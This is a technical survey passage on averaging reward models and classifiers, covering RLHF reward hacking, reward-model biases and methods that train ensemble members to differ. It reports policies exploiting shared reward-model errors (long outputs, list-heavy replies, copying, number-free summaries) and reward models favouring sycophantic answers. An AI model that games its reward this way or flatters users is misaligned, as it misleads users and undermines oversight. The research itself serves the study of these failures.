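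Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the outputs of five reward models and used the average to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original policy.

| Task and size of reward model | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
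| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining seeds gave the best results in every row. Normally only output averaging can take advantage of this, because weight averaging needs a shared pretrained start. A hyperparameter sweep that starts from one pretrained model also keeps whatever errors that model brings to every run. (Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary hyperparameters, so a sweep might still do better than new fine-tuning seeds alone.)

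In reinforcement learning, averaging reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty for moving away from the original policy, the larger model's average score for the summaries was −1.78 when one reward model guided training, −1.31 with five fine-tuning seeds, and −0.82 with five pretraining seeds. A stronger penalty improved the scores in all three cases, with the best between about −0.4 and −0.3.

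The larger model used to evaluate the reward models had trained on the same preference data, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, which had not been trained on those data. Averaging still helped in the PaLM-2 evaluation, but that evaluation also showed more reward hacking.

### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for dramatic changes in the trained policies' answers. They compared policies trained against single reward models with a policy trained against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds.

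| Task | What changed after training against the average |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | The share containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, and so did the longest stretch of text shared with the post |
| Factual summaries of news | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

In the preference data for the Reddit summaries, preferred summaries were already slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. Reinforcement learning made these differences very large. For the news summaries, the reward was only for factual consistency, and a short summary without numbers has fewer chances to be wrong. Averaging couldn't correct any of these patterns because all the reward models rewarded them.

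The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A shared error therefore doesn't have to come from a visible correlation in the data.

Only three of the five single reward models raised the share of lists to about 50 per cent, but the average raised it just as high. As with the bonus for padding, averaging can weaken a preference and still leave it worth exploiting.

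### Which biases current reward models share

Newer reward models share some biases but not others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and one older one. To measure length bias, they took school maths problems and compared each incorrect answer with a short correct answer and a long correct one. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

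All five models showed a length bias, but in different directions. The older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The curation seems to have overcorrected. Averaging the older model with a newer one might therefore cancel part of the bias. But the difference probably comes from the data, so the engineer can't expect to reproduce it by changing the learning rate.

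All five models shared two other biases. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was expressed with uncertainty. They also showed *sycophancy*, which here means favouring an answer because the user suggested it. On questions it could otherwise judge correctly, each model favoured the user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Averaging these models might reduce the extremes, but it would leave both biases in place.

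Biases do seem to cancel in one case from image generation. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) compares reward models that score pictures in which an AI model has filled in a missing region. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright lighting, vivid colours and complex compositions, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. Combining several reward models gave more balanced pictures. In a follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the combination also gave the best results as the amount of training data grew. However, these reward models were developed separately and have opposite biases, so they differ far more than runs from one sweep are likely to.

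### How much independent judgement an average contains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit that correlated errors place on averaging as an equivalent number of independent models. For $M$ reward models with errors of equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, that number is

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

In tests with reward models from several families, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Under this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

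A policy that searches harder can use up this benefit. Suppose the policy writes $K$ answers and the average picks the best. Afrin and Shihab show that for normally distributed errors, the expected amount by which the average overrates its choice is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from an offset that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the average's error. Using four models worth 1.5 independent ones divides $v$ by 1.5, but going from 16 answers to 64 multiplies $\log K$ by 1.5. The average of four models choosing among 64 answers therefore has the same bound as a single model choosing among 16.

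They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every reward model raises an answer's score by one point, the answer may be better or all the models may be making the same mistake, and the models disagree by the same amount in both cases. To tell the difference, an engineer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human judgements or maths problems with known answers.

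Averaging had a modest benefit. On school maths problems, averaging five reward models led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). More complex ways of combining the scores were no better than the plain average at selecting correct answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators. Its accuracy on maths problems improved at first, but as training continued, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The same collapse occurred with a single evaluator. Combining the judgements made the reward smoother, but the model apparently learned strategies that scored well with all the evaluators.

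*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a more optimistic result, a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But as with the classifiers, adding runs does not remove an error that the runs make on average.

### New data and direct corrections

If the reward models share an error because they share data, collecting different data may help more than training more models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the RLHF process four times. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers, a large reward model compared them in place of human labellers, and a new small reward model was trained on the comparisons.

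Averaging the outputs or the weights of the reward models from all the rounds did about as well as using only the latest one. Training one reward model on all the comparisons did better. Pooling the data in this way also beat weight averaging for gender bias in the tweet experiment. With larger reward models, output averaging improved and came close to pooling by the fourth round, so its disadvantage may shrink with scale. Wolf and colleagues point out that their reward models were each trained on different data, unlike those in *WARM*, so their result does not directly contradict the gains reported there.

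Another option is to correct a known bias directly. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's internal features that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general set of answers. A similar correction reduced the bias against uncertainty, but correcting for sycophancy also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

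Correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias with another. They recommend training a policy or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. An engineer who averages reward models to reduce a bias could run the same check.

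## Training models to differ on purpose

On the four-image collages, every run used the handwritten digit, so averaging the runs could not have reduced their reliance on it. Several groups have therefore changed training to push models to use different features. Many of these groups then pick one of the resulting models instead of averaging them.

### A penalty on responding to the same features

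Teney and colleagues train a set of models together and penalise any two whose scores respond to the same changes in the input. Write $s_i(x)$ for the score that model $i$ gives its top class on input $x$. The *input gradient* $\nabla_x s_i(x)$ lists how much this score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The similarity of two models at $x$ is the dot product of their gradients:

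$$\delta_{ij}(x)=\nabla_x s_i(x)\cdot\nabla_x s_j(x).$$

Training then minimises

$$\sum_i L_i+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \delta_{ij}(x_k),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary training loss of model $i$, $x_k$ is a training example and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the input is just the engineer's two numbers, $h$ for shape and $g$ for background. Two models that both output $h+2g$ have the gradient $(1,2)$, so their similarity is 5. If one model outputs $h$ and the other outputs $2g$, their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so their similarity is 0. The penalty is therefore lower when each model uses a different feature.

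All the models have to fit the training labels, so they give similar answers on the training examples. As an input moves away from a training example, each model's score changes roughly in proportion to that model's gradient, so models with different gradients start to give different answers. Pushing the models' weights apart wouldn't guarantee different answers, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

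On the collages, the penalty produced some models that used each of the four images. With 32 models, the best scores were 81.8 per cent on the house numbers, 69.2 on the clothes and 61.1 on the everyday objects, compared with about 50 from ordinary training. With 96 models, they rose to 84.7, 71.7 and 61.7. Each model typically did well on only one of the four test sets, and more models used the digits or the clothes than the other two images, so an average of the whole set would probably still favour some features over others.

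### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Another approach uses unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the core feature come apart. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one model in the usual way and then train a new one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the existing model on the unlabelled images. They call the method D-BAT. If the existing model gives "cow" probability $p$ and the new one gives it $q$, the penalty for an unlabelled photograph is

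$$-\log\big(p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose the existing model uses the background and gives "cow" a probability of 0.1 for a cow on a beach. If the new model also gives 0.1, the penalty is 1.71. If it gives 0.9, which it can do by using the animal's shape, the penalty falls to 0.20.

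Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with two equally predictive features. If the existing model uses only one of them, the new model will use only the other. When colour perfectly predicted a digit's label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent. On the joined digits and photographs, where the photograph determined the right answer at test time, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent.

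The second result depended heavily on the unlabelled images. When their photographs showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, accuracy reached only 58.0 per cent. The method can also fail completely if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images. For example, if the engineer used unlabelled pencil drawings, the new model could keep using the background on photographs and reverse its answers on drawings.

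*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output layers, called heads. On unlabelled images, DivDis penalises the *mutual information* between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce two heads that use the same feature but always give opposite answers. Penalising mutual information discourages this, because mutual information is high when one head's answer determines the other's.

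Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose training data had no exceptions to the shortcut. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4 for their implementation of the gradient penalty. Each method had only two models or heads, which puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, since it seems to work better with dozens.

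The engineer would need unlabelled photographs with a suitable mix of backgrounds. If 98 per cent of them showed the usual backgrounds, a shape head and a background head would agree on 98 per cent of the photographs, so the penalty would treat them as nearly identical.

### Why selection usually beats averaging here

Suppose the training succeeds and the engineer has one model that uses only shape and another that uses only the background. For a cow on a beach, the shape model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the background model gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which is a tie on the kind of picture she cares about. The tie can warn her that a person should look at the photograph, and Pagliardini and colleagues recommend their ensembles partly for such uncertainty estimates. But to get the right answer, she has to choose between the two models.

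The table compares selection with averaging. The first two rows use the gradient penalty with 64 models, and the others use D-BAT with two models. BAR contains photographs of six activities, and its test photographs show them in unfamiliar settings, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. PACS and Office-Home test models on a new visual style, and Camelyon17 tests them on tumour images from a new hospital.

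| Dataset | Ordinary training, best model | Ordinary training, average | Trained to differ, best model | Trained to differ, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 64.9% | 63.1% | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| PACS | 82.9% | 82.0% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

Training models to differ improved the average in every row, but the best single model still beat that average on every dataset except Office-Home. For BAR and PACS, Teney and colleagues chose the best model by its accuracy on the test images, so those figures show what a perfect selection method could achieve. However, a model chosen on PACS paintings also did better at detecting horses and people in a different collection, so the chosen models were not just lucky on one test set.

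Selecting a model requires information that the training photographs don't contain. Teney and colleagues point out that the BAR photographs and labels would serve equally well for recognising places. Nothing in them shows that the person matters more than the background. The engineer can supply the missing information by labelling some photographs of cows on sand, or by checking which parts of an image affect each model's score.

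DivDis needs very few labels because it uses them on the images where the heads disagree most. Sixteen labels were enough to choose reliably between two heads. Applying the same selection step to two ordinary models gave only 36.0 per cent on the modified Waterbirds, because neither model was a good choice.

DivDis did less well on the standard version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1 per cent when researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6 per cent without them.

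### Models that correct each other

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, make models differ by limiting the image information each one can use. Their shape model receives only the edges in an image. Their texture model processes only small patches at a time, so it can't use the overall outline.

In one test, they tinted each labelled training image with a colour that depended on its class. On test images without the tint, the texture model scored 13.1 per cent, an ordinary network 14.0 and the shape model 56.0. The shape model did better because edge detection removes most of the colour. Averaging the models' predictions gave lower accuracy than using the shape model alone, because the weaker models pulled the result down.

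*Co-training* worked better. Each model labels a set of unlabelled, untinted images, and the most confident labels from both become new training data for both. The process repeats with more images each time. Since the shape model's labels don't depend on the tint, the texture model has to use other features to fit them. Its accuracy rose to 55.3 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent when it trained on its own labels.

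Finally, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry trained an ordinary network on the combined labels. It scored 57.9 per cent, within a tenth of a point of a network trained on labels from the shape model alone, so the texture model had added almost nothing. Co-training was more useful on CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and, in the labelled data, all the women were blond and none of the men were. The final network scored 92.0 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for one trained on labels from the best shape model alone.

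The method works only if the shortcut does not hold in the unlabelled images, since otherwise nothing in them contradicts it. At least one of the models must also be unable to use the shortcut easily, or both will produce labels that follow it. Edge detection might not stop the engineer's model from using the background, because grass leaves many more edges than smooth sand. She would do better to give one model photographs with the background removed.

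### Different augmentations, averaged repeatedly

Unlike most of these methods, *DART* (Jain, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) produces a single network by averaging weights. It first trains one network on a mixture of augmentations, such as blanking out a square of the image or pasting in part of another image. It then makes several copies of the network and trains each with a different augmentation. Every few dozen epochs, it averages the copies' weights and restarts all the copies from the average.

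The repeated restarts keep the copies close enough to each other to be averaged. In one experiment without restarts, the copies trained separately for hundreds of epochs at a high learning rate, and the averaged model's accuracy eventually fell to zero.

On CIFAR-100, DART scored 86.5 per cent, compared with 85.6 for one network trained on all the augmentations. When every copy used the same mixture of augmentations, the score was 86.1, so more than half of the gain came from repeated averaging rather than from different augmentations. On DomainBed, where most copies trained on a single domain, average accuracy rose from 63.3 to 66.1 per cent, and from 66.9 to 67.9 for a baseline that already averaged weights during training.

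Jain, Addepalli and colleagues also claim that DART delays the learning of spurious features. In their theoretical model, each image consists of a patch that identifies its class and a patch of random noise. They prove that if $m$ copies learn independent noise, averaging their weights makes the noise take about $m$ times as long to learn. They also prove that averaging during training as well as at the end delays this learning further.

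This noise is more like the swapped labels in *WARM* than the engineer's background, because a network can use it only to memorise individual examples. The proof assumes that the copies learn the noise independently, which wouldn't hold for a grass background they all learn to use. Jain, Addepalli and colleagues treat a spurious feature as a mixture of the two kinds of patch and say that results for it follow from their proofs. But their main evidence is accuracy on CIFAR, DomainBed and similar datasets, which doesn't isolate reliance on a shortcut.

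### When forced diversity makes the average worse

Making models differ can also harm their average. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, many with an added reward or penalty for disagreement on the training images. Rewarding disagreement improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks but harmed 61 per cent of the ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three 18-layer networks fell from 71.5 per cent with ordinary training to 71.1 per cent with a moderate reward and 70.2 per cent with a strong one.

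Their explanation starts from an exact split of the ensemble's loss:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss of the members}-\text{diversity}.$$

Diversity here means the gap between the other two terms. It is zero when all the members make the same prediction and grows as their predictions differ more. More diversity therefore helps only if it outweighs any drop in the members' individual performance.

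Suppose three models each give the right class a probability of 0.98. Each model's cross-entropy loss is 0.02, and so is the loss of their average. To make them differ, training lowers one probability to 0.4. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.08, but the members' average loss rises by 0.30, so the ensemble's loss rises by 0.22. The other two models can't compensate, because their probabilities are already close to 1.

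This is the usual case for large networks, which are confident and correct on most images. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly labelled most of the test images on which the reward increased disagreement. Small networks are more often uncertain or wrong, and disagreement can help in those cases. Large networks that predict a number instead of a class can also benefit, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

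This is consistent with the results for D-BAT and DivDis, which require the models to agree with the labels on the training images and reward disagreement only on unlabelled images where the shortcut may fail. Abe and colleagues rewarded disagreement on the training images themselves, where disagreement mostly turns correct answers into wrong ones. They found the same pattern on newly collected photographs resembling CIFAR-10, but those photographs don't test whether a model relies on a shortcut.

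They also compared more than 1,000 ensembles of independently trained networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the members were equally accurate. Using better members helped much more, even though better networks tend to make more similar predictions. So a poor hyperparameter setting is probably not worth including just because it makes the engineer's models more varied.

Forcing language models to differ has also failed to help. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained small language models on simple stories and tested ensembles of them on Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging models that differed only in their random seeds gave a cross-entropy of 7.68. Penalizing similar internal features gave 7.69 to 7.72. Rewarding different predictions, or giving extra training weight to words that earlier models predicted poorly, gave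 7.65 to 7.69. The uncertainty was typically about 0.02, so none of these methods clearly beat the ordinary ensemble.

Yunis also tried weighting the members differently for each word, according to their uncertainty or how far they differed from the rest. The results were 7.69 and 7.67, compared with 7.68 for equal weights. One reason for the failures may be that a model can avoid a penalty on similar features without changing what it does. The penalised models had dissimilar internal features, but the gradients from their prediction task were about as similar as before. These tests contained no planted shortcut, so they show only that the methods didn't improve predictions on a new kind of text.

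### Joining features instead of averaging

Averaging gives little weight to a useful feature that only a few runs learn, like the hoof in the earlier example. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, avoid this by keeping every run's features. They take the list of numbers that each network computes just before its final layer, join the lists end to end, and train one new final layer on the result. With $\Phi_i(x)$ for the list from run $i$, the new score is

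$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\cdot\Phi_i(x),$$

and training chooses the weights $w_i$. Averaging the runs' raw scores is the special case in which each $w_i$ is the run's original final layer divided by $k$.

If three runs in ten have learned to recognise a hoof, the joined list contains that feature at full strength, and the new layer can give it as much weight as the data support. Unlike averaging, the new layer can also remove the background completely, for example by outputting $h+0g$ when one run's features contain the hoof feature $h$ and another's contain the background feature $g$.

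Zhang and Bottou trained ten 50-layer networks on ImageNet with different seeds and reused their features for other tasks. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, a new final layer scored 37.9 per cent with one network's features and 49.7 per cent with all ten. With four networks' features, it scored 46.6 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for a single wide network of about the same total size and 41.9 per cent when the four were trained together as one network.

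They attribute this to training, which doesn't reward a network for keeping features that are redundant in the training data. If a network already recognises cars by their wheels, for example, it may not keep a feature for headlights, even though that feature could be the one that works in a new setting. Weight decay seems to make the problem worse. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay scored 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 91.4 without it, but its features scored only 29.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 49.7.

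Training networks to differ did help when Yunis joined their features in this way. Networks trained on small ImageNet images with a penalty on similar features reached 35.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 after a final layer was retrained, compared with 29.8 per cent for networks that differed only in their seeds. This may be because the new layer can give useless features little or no weight, whereas an equal average includes every model's errors.

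As with retraining a single network's final layer, the engineer would need photographs that show each animal on both backgrounds, and enough of them to fit a layer with many thousands of inputs. At least one run must also have learned the animal's shape. On the version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its usual background, retraining an ordinary network's final layer with 128 labelled images did worse than DivDis did with four labelled images.
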